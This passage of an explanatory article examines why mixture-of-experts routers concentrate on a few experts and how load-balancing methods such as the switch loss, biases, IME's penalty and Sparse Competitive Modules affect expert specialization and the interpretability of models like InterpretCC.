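Even an expert that should get more weight can therefore go unused for a long time. Recovery can be much faster with three or more experts if those with the most weight also perform worst. When the router lowers their weights, all the other weights rise, including the unused expert's. Each tenfold drop in that expert's starting weight then adds a roughly fixed amount to the recovery time instead of multiplying it by ten.

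Xu and colleagues also prove that in a simplified model where the experts keep learning, every expert ends up with a weight above zero. Routing may still concentrate on a few experts, because learning stops once the combined prediction is correct, and some weights may be tiny at that point.

They tested recovery in a small language model with eight experts per layer and no balancing penalty, trained on AG News, the source of InterpretCC's news articles. They reduced one expert's average weight to between 0.5 and 4 percent, trained for 1,024 more steps, and counted the expert as recovered once its weight was at least 5 percent at two checks in a row. In a second version of each run, they removed something that might have helped the expert recover by giving it and its main rival the same router updates for the news category in which the neglected expert had the most weight.

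This raised the average recovery time from 796 steps to about 840, counting experts that never recovered as 1,024 steps. The 95 percent confidence interval for the delay was 31 to 58 steps. An expert apparently recovers sooner if it has an advantage over its rival in some category, but the effect is small, and other factors explain most of the recovery time.

### Does soft training protect InterpretCC?

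The soft masks that Swamy and colleagues use during training probably weaken the feedback, although this is inferred from the design, not measured. If two subnetworks have weights of 0.6 and 0.1 for an example, the second gets roughly a sixth as much training from that example as the first. With hard routing to only the first subnetwork, the second would get no training from it.

The temperature of 10 that worked well for InterpretCC's education and medical data may also help spread the weights more evenly. In a softmax at that temperature, a gap of 2 between two scores makes one weight only 1.2 times the other, compared with 7.4 times at a temperature of 1. However, training can offset a high temperature by making the scores larger.

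InterpretCC's subnetworks also can't easily learn each other's roles. The pure science subnetwork never receives sports words, so more training can't teach it to handle them. In an ordinary mixture of experts, any expert could learn any role, so an early lead can determine which experts the router uses most.

Feedback could still contribute to the concentration. Eigen and colleagues found the loop in a mixture that was also soft, and a subnetwork with a very small weight learns slowly even if it never stops learning. A useful group of features could therefore look useless because its subnetwork had a bad start.

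### Some topics are more common than others

Suppose a collection of texts covers ten topics, and each topic's share is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The most common topic makes up 34 percent of the texts, the second 17 percent and the tenth 3 percent. A model with one expert per topic and a perfect router would use its experts in these proportions. Its three busiest experts would handle 63 percent of the texts, even if nothing had gone wrong in training.

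The effective number of experts in this model is 7.3 out of 10 by the entropy measure. A moderate skew in the data can therefore explain moderately uneven use, but not a router that sends nearly everything to one expert. That would require extremely skewed data or another cause adding to the imbalance.

Feedback can magnify a small skew. In Kiselev's equation, a constant push of 0.1 toward one expert leads to a 55 to 45 split if a is 1, but a 98 to 2 split if a is 4 and the experts start out equal. The data determine which expert is favored, but most of the imbalance comes from training. An engineer who noticed that the favored expert handled the more common topic could easily attribute all of the imbalance to the data.

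Swamy and colleagues used the same number of articles from each of the four categories for InterpretCC's news model, so an excess of sports articles, for example, can't explain the uneven use of subnetworks. But an equal number of articles per category doesn't produce an even spread across Dewey classes. Dewey places sports under arts and recreation, for instance, and no news category corresponds to religion. The words in the articles could therefore still be quite skewed toward some Dewey classes.

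### Work that every input needs

Every English sentence has grammar, whether it is about law or chemistry. If one expert handles grammar, the router should choose it for every sentence.

Suppose a model has ten experts and runs two for each text. One expert handles grammar, and each of the others handles one of nine equally common topics. The grammar expert runs for every text and each topic expert runs for 11 percent of them. If the two active experts have equal weights, the grammar expert gets half of all the weight, and the effective number of experts is 6 out of 10. This looks more concentrated than the model with skewed topics, even though the division is sensible.

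Some language models have standing committees, groups of experts that the router uses across subjects. The researchers who found them suggest that these experts may do work that every subject needs. But a collapsed router would also use the same experts for every subject, so their use across subjects isn't enough to establish this explanation. It would also take evidence from the experts' outputs that they do something useful and distinct.

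InterpretCC's subnetworks have less opportunity to do work that most inputs need. In the news model, they don't normally see whole sentences, so they can't analyze the grammar. If a subnetwork runs for most articles, the reason is more likely to be the group of words it handles.

### How the features are grouped

A text subnetwork can contribute only when an article contains words from its group. If each word's group were independent of the other words in the article, a group covering 0.5 percent of all words would appear in 16 percent of news articles, which average 35 words. A group covering 5 percent would appear in 83 percent of articles, and one covering 20 percent in practically all of them. Subnetworks with large groups can therefore run on many more articles, even if the router treats every group the same way. To correct for this, a researcher could divide the number of times a subnetwork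 ran by the number of articles that contained any of its words.

The news model must assign every word to a Dewey class, even words such as "said" and "Tuesday" that fit none of them well. Swamy and colleagues suspect that the language class is a catch-all for such words. If so, its subnetwork receives some input from almost every article.

Some groups are also more useful than others for predicting the answer. In a table, every group has a value for every case, so all of them could always run. A router that learns which groups reduce the error should use the informative ones more often. This may be why GPT-4's small competency group got more use than its much larger group of interaction patterns. A designer would want the router to favor an informative group, but relying heavily on a catch-all group makes the explanations worse.

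### Tests that tell the causes apart

Retraining the model or changing the test data would have different results depending on the cause. The table covers cases where only one cause is at work.

| Cause | Retrain from a new random start | Test on equal numbers of each topic | Retrain without the favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The favorite's role often changes | Use stays uneven | Another subnetwork becomes the favorite, with little loss |
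| Skewed data | The same topic dominates | Use evens out | Another subnetwork takes over the common topic |
| Common work | The same kind of work dominates | Use stays uneven | Another subnetwork takes over the common work |
| Grouping | The same group dominates | Use may change if the mix of words changes | Accuracy falls if no other group has the same information |

The simplest test is to repeat the training from different random seeds. Experts in an ordinary mixture are numbered arbitrarily, so a researcher has to compare what the favored experts do rather than their numbers. InterpretCC's named groups make this comparison easier. If each of ten groups were equally likely to become the favorite, three runs would all favor the same group only 1 percent of the time. But agreement doesn't entirely rule out feedback, because the same group may take an early lead in every run if its features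 are the quickest to learn from.

Forced rerouting means sending a favored subnetwork's inputs to another subnetwork. If the other subnetwork does just as well, there is no good reason for the router's preference. If it does worse, it may be unsuited to those inputs, or it may not have been trained on them. In the example with two lines, the red line does badly on every point only because it was never trained.

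A fairer test would let the other subnetwork train on the rerouted inputs before comparing the two. Kiselev's hysteresis suggests a further test, in which an engineer raises a neglected subnetwork's score during continued training and then removes the increase. If use returns to the old pattern, the data or the task probably support it. If the neglected subnetwork keeps its new share and the model is at least as accurate as before, the old pattern was largely an accident of training.

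Retraining a model without its most-used subnetwork shows whether the model needed it. In an ordinary mixture of experts, the others can usually take over, so it is more useful to check whether the same role reappears. If a new expert takes on grammar in every run, grammar is probably a real part of the task. In InterpretCC, removing a subnetwork also removes its features, and the other subnetworks can't recover them. A large loss of accuracy would show that the group had information the model needed, but a small loss would be harder to interpret because another group might contain much the same information.

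The available evidence on InterpretCC suggests that routing concentrates mostly because of how the inputs are grouped. Regrouping the measures for the same students changed how concentrated the subnetwork use looked. In the news model, the categories are balanced and the training is soft, so the language subnetwork is plausibly used heavily because its group is a catch-all. Swamy and colleagues already trained each model three times, so checking whether the same groups dominated each time would take little extra work.

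A researcher could also test the catch-all explanation directly by removing every word that isn't clearly similar to any Dewey subtopic and retraining the news model. If the language subnetwork ran much less often and accuracy stayed the same, about half of the original explanations would have included a group that wasn't needed for accuracy.

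## Can use be evened out without spoiling specialization?

If training has left a model stuck using one subnetwork for everything, spreading the inputs more evenly can make its routes informative again. But if use is uneven because some kinds of input are more common, forcing equal use can send inputs to subnetworks that don't suit them. Most balancing methods treat both cases the same because they only measure how much each subnetwork is used.

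### Noise and a penalty on unequal weights

Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to each subnetwork's score during training, before the router picked the top k. In the used-car model, subnetworks 2 and 3 have scores of 1.0 and 0.1. If both scores get noise with a standard deviation of 1, subnetwork 3 outscores subnetwork 2 in about 26 percent of draws, so it sometimes runs for such cars and can learn from them.

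Noise gives neglected experts some training, but it doesn't push the router toward equal use. To do that, Shazeer and colleagues added an importance loss. An expert's importance is the sum of its gate weights over a batch, and the loss is the squared coefficient of variation of these sums, multiplied by a constant.

Experts can have equal importance but unequal loads. An expert that runs on 10 tokens with a weight of 0.8 each has the same importance as one that runs on 80 tokens with a weight of 0.1 each, but the second does eight times as much work. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added another penalty for differences in the number of tokens each expert receives.

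### The switch loss

Many later models use a single penalty instead, the switch loss that Pavlitska and colleagues tested on image networks. It is named after the Switch Transformer, a language model from 2021. For N experts, the loss is

L = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert over all tokens, including those it sends elsewhere.

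Suppose four experts receive shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and their average probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The products are 0.42, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46. The loss is four times that sum, or 1.84. If all the shares and probabilities were 0.25, the loss would be 1.

The shares are counts, so training can't adjust them smoothly, but it can adjust the probabilities. Raising Pᵢ increases the loss in proportion to fᵢ. In this example, raising the first expert's probability increases the loss seven times as much as raising any other expert's by the same amount, so training shifts probability away from the first expert. Engineers multiply the loss by a small number before adding it to the prediction error. If that number is too large, training makes the router spread tokens evenly but makes the model's predictions worse.

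### Capacity limits and experts that choose

A capacity limit caps how many tokens an expert can process in a batch. With 100 tokens, four experts and one choice per token, an even load is 25 tokens each, and a capacity factor of 1.2 sets the limit at 30. If the router sends 70 tokens to expert 1, the expert processes 30 of them and the model drops the other 40. No expert in that layer processes the dropped tokens, so a record of the router's choices would list expert 1 for 40 tokens it never processed.

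Engineers can also reverse the choice and let each subnetwork pick the tokens that score highest for it. The next table shows both methods for four cars and two subnetworks. In the last column, each subnetwork picks two cars.

| Car | Score for subnetwork 1 | Score for subnetwork 2 | Subnetwork if the car chooses | Subnetwork if the subnetworks choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
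| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |

The load is now even, but car C goes to subnetwork 2 only because cars A and B filled subnetwork 1. Replacing car B with a second car like D would send car C to subnetwork 1 and change its explanation, even though car C itself had not changed. In general, an input can also end up with several subnetworks or none.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Race*, faced a similar problem in an image generator where all pairs of tokens and experts compete for a fixed number of places. They learn a score threshold during training and apply it to each image separately, so the other images in the batch no longer affect the routing. Letting experts choose tokens is awkward in language models, which write one token at a time and can't compare a token with later ones. Li says this is partly why the method hasn't replaced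 top-k selection in those models.

### Changing the choice without a penalty

A newer method adds an adjustable bias bᵢ to each expert's score when the router selects the top k. After each batch, it changes each bias by a small fixed step, down if the expert's load was above average and up if it was below.

For the used car with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, the router normally picks subnetworks 1 and 2. Suppose subnetwork 2 has been used heavily and has a bias of −0.5, while subnetwork 3 has been used little and has a bias of 0.5. Adding the biases changes their scores to 0.5 and 0.6, so subnetwork 3 runs instead of subnetwork 2. The gate weights still come from the original scores, which gives 0.87 for subnetwork 1 and 0.13 for subnetwork 3, and the estimate rises from 8.4 to 11.3.

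The method is often called loss-free because it adds no penalty to the training loss, so balancing interferes less with learning to predict. But someone reading the route might conclude that subnetwork 3 suits this car better than subnetwork 2, even though the router scored subnetwork 2 higher. To understand the choice, the reader would also need to see the biases.

Step size also matters. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a step of 0.001 led to far more uneven loads as the number of experts grew.

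### Balancing over more text

The same penalty can have different effects depending on how much text it covers. Suppose a model has four experts, and its router sends four equally long texts, about law, chemistry, sports and music, each entirely to a different expert. If the switch loss is calculated for each text separately, one expert has a share and a probability of 1 each time, so the loss is 4, the highest possible value for this kind of routing. If it is calculated over all four texts together, every expert has a share and a probability of 0.25, so the loss is 1.

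Balancing within each text would therefore push the router to spread the law text over all four experts, while balancing over the whole batch would allow this ideal division. Training software often calculates the loss over only one device's tokens, which may come from a single text. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) names OpenMoE as an early model that balanced over such small batches, whereas Qwen3 balances over the whole batch.

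### Shared experts, and what models use in 2026

Designers can also assign processing that all text needs, such as grammar, to shared experts. Shared experts alone don't even out the use of routed experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has them and still has a standing committee of heavily used routed experts. But shared experts can make the routing record easier to read, because a user knows in advance that they always run.

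In a survey from August 2026, written with the help of an AI coding assistant, Li describes the most common combination of design choices in large language models. The router sends each token to its top k experts, and a loss over a large batch or a set of biases balances their use. Shared experts are optional. With software that can handle uneven batches, the model doesn't need to drop tokens.

DeepSeek-V3 mainly uses biases but keeps a very weak penalty on imbalance within a single text, so it isn't entirely free of balancing losses, though people sometimes claim it is. The large Qwen3 model has no shared experts and relies on balancing over the whole batch. Kimi-VL, a model for text and images, uses biases, a method that *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) calls "empirically popular".

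### Every expert used, but not equally

Ismail and colleagues wanted each expert in IME to handle part of the data, but saw no reason for these parts to be the same size. Their penalty for n experts is

L = (e^(−kU₁) + e^(−kU₂) + … + e^(−kUₙ)) / n − e^(−k)

where Uᵢ is expert i's average gate weight and k is a number the user sets. (This k has nothing to do with the k in top-k selection.) An idle expert adds 1/n to the penalty, and an expert with a large share adds almost nothing.

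The table compares this penalty with the squared coefficient of variation for three experts.

| Shares | Squared coefficient of variation | IME penalty, k = 10 | IME penalty, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.88 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

This loss also pushes toward equality, since even use still gives the lowest penalty, but most of the pressure comes from nearly idle experts. At k = 10, a small increase in share lowers the penalty about 25 times as much for an expert with a 1 percent share as for one with a third. At k = 30, an uneven division that still uses every expert, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, adds almost no penalty.

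Removing the penalty raised the error on the store sales data from 1,299 to 1,370 with a linear router and from 671 to 711 with a neural one. Both increases are smaller than the reported spreads of 97 and 94, so they are only weak evidence that the penalty improves accuracy. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that every expert gets used. On an artificial time series, the version with a neural router used only two of its three experts.

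Ismail and colleagues didn't compare their penalty with one that requires equal use. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026), a study of artificial data, suggests that a strict penalty could hurt models like IME. In its tests with 16 linear experts, a push toward equal use could make training less likely to find a good solution in the time allowed, even when the true groups in the data were the same size.

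### Why equal load and clear roles can conflict

Large models spread their experts over many chips, and a layer can't finish until the busiest chip does. With one expert per chip and loads of 70, 10, 10 and 10 tokens, a layer takes roughly 2.8 times as long as with 25 tokens on each chip. This is a good reason to want equal loads, but it has nothing to do with what each expert specializes in.

Evening out use can conflict with specialization, as the earlier example of ten topics shows. The most common topic made up 34 percent of the texts, and the two rarest together made up about 7 percent. If each of ten experts must handle 10 percent of the texts, the most common topic needs more than three experts, while the two rarest together don't fill one. A label such as "sports" would then apply to several experts, and another expert would need a label that covers unrelated topics.

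Engineers can meet part of the hardware requirement without making the experts equal. If one chip holds two experts with loads of 40 and 10 tokens, and another holds two with 25 each, both chips have the same amount of work. DeepSeek-V2 has a separate penalty for imbalance between devices. DeepSeek-V3 also copies its busiest experts onto other devices once the model is in use. This spreads the work without changing which experts process each token, but the copies take up memory. Li considers it an open question how much balancing engineers can move from training to deployment.

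*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that a model can have perfectly equal loads and clearly distinct experts at the same time. The proof constructs a suitable division of the tokens into equal parts, but it doesn't show that those parts would match topics a person would recognize, or that training would produce them.

### Perfectly even and still redundant

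Yuan and colleagues use a small example to illustrate that equal loads don't guarantee distinct experts. Four experts process four tokens, and two experts run for each token. The table shows two possible ways to divide the tokens among the experts.

| Token | Duplicate experts | Varied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| D | 3 and 4 | 2 and 4 |

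Every expert processes two tokens in both columns, so both score perfectly on any measure of load. But in the middle column, experts 1 and 2 always run together, and so do experts 3 and 4. Each pair works like one larger expert, so a reader who knows that expert 1 ran learns nothing from seeing expert 2. If the four tokens are equally common, the route provides one bit of information, compared with two bits for the varied pairs.

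Yuan and colleagues therefore propose a router similarity loss that penalizes pairs of experts that run together unusually often. The duplicate experts 1 and 2 share two tokens, three times the average for the six possible pairs, so their overlap counts three times as much in the loss. With the varied pairs, they share one token, so their overlap counts 1.5 times as much.

The researchers tested this loss on an image generator with 32 experts, four of which ran per token on average. In the table, image error is the FID score, which measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones. Excess load is the busiest expert's load minus the average load, divided by the average.

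| Training | Image error | Excess load of the busiest expert | Variety of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 11.38 | 6.38 | 19.0% |
| Ordinary balancing loss | 11.67 | 2.05 | 72.4% |
| Router similarity loss | 10.77 | 0.85 | 83.1% |

The ordinary loss made expert use much more even but produced slightly worse images than no balancing. It also greatly increased the variety of expert pairs, so balancing can produce duplicate experts, as in the small example, but usually doesn't. The similarity loss did best on all three measures. But variety doesn't show that the experts have clear roles, because a router that chose pairs at random would also use a wide variety.

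### A test with known roles

It is hard to tell whether balancing spoils specialization when nobody knows how the experts should divide the work. *MoE Routing Testbed* avoided this problem by training a small model on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, such as Korean, Hebrew and Thai. The model had 32 experts and ran four per token, so an ideal router could reserve four experts for each language.

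They also built a reference router that enforced this division. Enforcing it for every token gave the worst predictions, because digits, punctuation and many names appear in all the languages. Enforcing it only for the most recognizable half of the tokens gave better predictions than any router that learned freely, so clear roles helped the model, at least in this setting.

The study measured purity and utilization. Purity is the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from one language, averaged over all experts. If an expert gets 80 percent of its language-specific tokens from Korean, its purity is 0.8. Utilization is the sum of the experts' shares of the load, with each share capped at an even split. With four experts, the cap is 0.25, so shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a utilization of 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.55. Perfectly even use gives 1.

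The researchers trained 98 versions of the model with four balancing methods: the switch loss, biases and two algorithms that assign tokens evenly or almost evenly. They also varied how strong the balancing was and how much text it covered, from one sequence of tokens to all 64 in a batch.

When the switch loss covered only one sequence, stronger balancing raised utilization and lowered purity almost linearly. When it covered more sequences, both could be high. The choice of balancing method mattered much less than the amount of text covered, and all four methods worked well with enough text. Capacity limits reduced purity, and stricter limits reduced it more. When a limit forced the model to drop many tokens, strong balancing over little text gave the best predictions, even though the experts were then less specialized.

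When the researchers trained the same 98 versions on an ordinary mixture of texts, the prediction error no longer reflected these differences. An engineer who checked only a small model's prediction error could therefore miss a large loss of specialization.

They also checked the result on a model with 9.6 billion parameters. Balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences gave about the same utilization, 0.96, but predictions improved as the number of sequences grew. The gains were largest on specialized texts such as scientific papers and mathematics. They take this as a sign of better specialization, although they had no reference division for these texts to compare with the routes.

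This is strong evidence that balancing doesn't have to destroy specialization, but the researchers deliberately gave the eight languages equal shares of the data so that the two goals would not conflict. The study can't show what happens when one topic is ten times as common as another. Languages with different scripts are also unusually easy to separate, and a reader can tell that a text is in Korean without looking at its route.

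*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) found a larger difference between methods. It measured how much information the choice of expert gives about which of seven domains a text comes from. Strengthening the balancing loss made use more even but reduced this information. At its strongest setting, the loss still produced less even use and preserved less domain information than either of two bias-based methods. The two studies used different models and data, and differences in how much text the methods covered could also explain part of the disagreement.

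### Near-perfect balance at a small cost

*Latent Prototype Routing* (Yang, 2025) changes how the router compares tokens with experts. (This is a different Yang from the first author of the MoE-X paper.) The router first compresses each token's hidden state to 16 numbers, then matches it with the most similar experts, each represented by a point in the same space. One training term pushes the compressed tokens apart so that they don't all end up near the same few experts.

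Yang tested the method on small versions of three language model designs, each with 0.6 billion parameters, 128 experts and eight active experts per token. The original versions used either a balancing loss or biases. In the table, a lower test loss means better predictions, and a Gini coefficient of 0 means the experts are used equally.

| Design | Test loss, original router | Test loss, new router | Gini, original router | Gini, new router |
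|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 3.683 | 3.747 | 0.635 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.673 | 3.720 | 0.790 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3 | 3.666 | 3.685 | 0.707 | 0.057 |

Use became almost perfectly even, but all three models predicted slightly worse, with perplexity about 2 to 7 percent higher. Yang overstates the result in concluding that the method solves the imbalance "without compromising model quality". Elsewhere in the paper, Yang explains the decline by noting that natural language falls into groups of very unequal size, so too much balancing can weaken specialization.

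That explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it, because Yang measured load and prediction error but not specialization. In shorter training runs, the method's extra training terms at moderate strength gave a test loss of 4.87 and a Gini coefficient of 0.060. Without them, the loss was 4.995 and the Gini coefficient was 0.72, so adding the terms at moderate strength helped. Making them ten times stronger raised the loss to 5.23 but barely changed the Gini coefficient, which was 0.044. The higher loss therefore probably came from the extra terms themselves rather than from more even use.

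### Even use with clearer roles

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) tried to get both even use and specialization from an ordinary image network. Their method, Sparse Competitive Modules (SCM), divides the neurons in a layer into modules and has no separate router. For each image, it keeps the module with the strongest activity and sets all the others to zero.

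SCM's penalty combines the two entropies that Kirsch and colleagues used to distinguish collapse from confident routing. It favors routing that clearly prefers one module for each image but uses the modules evenly over a batch. SCM can also let modules grow or shrink while the total size stays fixed, so a module with a harder task can get more neurons instead of more images.

The table compares SCM with two other methods on 100 classes of photographs. The first keeps all the modules on and trains the connections to form separate clusters. For this method, "used" means the most active module. The second adds an ordinary trained router with a balancing loss. The information column shows how many bits the choice of module reveals about an image's class.

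| Modules | Method | Accuracy (%) | Effective number of modules | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Clustered connections | 57.9 | 3.83 | 0.07 |
| 4 | Trained router | 57.6 | 3.25 | 0.72 |
| 4 | SCM | 57.9 | 3.97 | 0.92 |
| 8 | Clustered connections | 58.7 | 7.83 | 0.09 |
| 8 | Trained router | 55.5 | 6.45 | 1.13 |
| 8 | SCM | 57.8 | 7.83 | 1.29 |
| 16 | Clustered connections | 57.6 | 15.09 | 0.16 |
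| 16 | Trained router | 51.0 | 14.34 | 1.30 |
| 16 | SCM | 56.8 | 15.52 | 1.87 |

With eight modules, clustered connections and SCM have the same effective number of modules, but SCM's choices carry about 14 times as much information about the class, so we can infer very little about specialization from evenness alone. SCM's modules were also both more evenly used and more informative than the trained router's, so more even use didn't come with less specialization here. In the main comparison, which used four modules, SCM reached 57.8 percent accuracy, compared with 58.8 percent for an unmodified network.

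Related classes also went to the same module about three times as often as chance would predict. But the choice among four modules could give up to two bits of information about an image's class, and SCM's choices gave less than one, which means many classes were still spread over several modules. The dataset also has similar numbers of images per class, which makes it easier to use modules evenly while keeping their roles clear, as in the test with eight languages.

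Rossigneux and Haroun also removed one module at a time. They assigned each class to the module that handled it most often, then compared how much accuracy fell on the removed module's own classes with how much it fell on all other classes. In the second of the network's three hidden layers, accuracy fell by 22.4 and 11.4 points, a gap of 11.0. The gap for an ordinary network was 10.6, so this result hardly supports the claim that SCM's modules have more distinct roles in that layer. The third layer provides much better evidence, with a gap of 18.2 points for SCM and 6.8 for the ordinary network.

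*Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) also adds separate training terms for specialization. In several language models, these terms left the subnetworks practically as evenly used as before, as long as the usual balancing loss stayed in place. The two goals can therefore be trained together if the training loss includes terms for both.

### Did anyone measure the explanations?

None of these studies tested whether balancing makes explanations better for the people who read them. Purity and information about classes are useful substitutes, because a label can't describe an expert well if the expert receives a random mixture of inputs. But an expert could receive only Korean text and still do something no reader could describe. The removal test by Rossigneux and Haroun comes closest, since it checks whether a module matters for its assigned classes, but it doesn't test whether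 a person can name the module's role or use that name to predict its behavior.

The user study by Ismail and colleagues compared IME with SHAP, not versions of IME with and without the penalty on idle experts.

A fairly simple, direct test would be to train the same model with several strengths of balancing, have people or a language model label the subnetworks, and measure how well the labels predict the routes of new inputs. The automatic scoring that Lasy and colleagues developed would suit the expert subnetworks in language models. For models like InterpretCC, teachers could instead try to predict how the output changes when a student's data change.

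### Balancing named groups

A penalty on unequal use makes less sense when each subnetwork has a fixed group of features. Suppose only 3 percent of news articles contain words about religion. Pushing the religion subnetwork toward a tenth of the total weight would give it weight in many articles where it receives no words. Its output would be the same for all of those articles, so the router could use it to shift the prediction without evidence from the group. The explanation would then list "religion" for an article that never mentions it.

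Changing the groups is usually a better remedy. A designer could, for example, split GPT-4's "interaction patterns" group of 22 measures into smaller groups for watching, pausing and clicking. The designer could also merge two rarely used groups that would lead a teacher to take the same action, which would give the merged group more test cases. But splitting a group can separate features that are informative only in combination, so the designer would have to check the accuracy again.

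Splitting a group also makes use look more even without changing what the model relies on. Suppose four groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 of the total weight. If the designer splits the largest into three groups with 0.2 each, the effective number of groups rises from 3.0 to 5.7. This improves the explanations only if the reader learns something different from each of the three new names.

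In the news model, the language class is the obvious one to split because it is the suspected catch-all. A designer could set a minimum similarity and send every word below it to a group called "unsorted words". If the old class ran for 500 of 1,000 articles, the new language group might run for 40 and the unsorted group for 480. Use would be as concentrated as before, but readers would no longer mistake leftover words for evidence about language.

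Some groups will still dominate because they are useful for nearly every prediction. If a model that makes predictions about students uses the regularity group for 95 percent of them, the designer could run that group for everyone, like a shared expert. The designer could then state once that the model always uses regularity, and list in each explanation only the groups that vary from student to student.

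Where use remains uneven, the designer can still publish how often each group runs and how much it contributes when it does. Publishing these figures doesn't reduce accuracy or change any routes.
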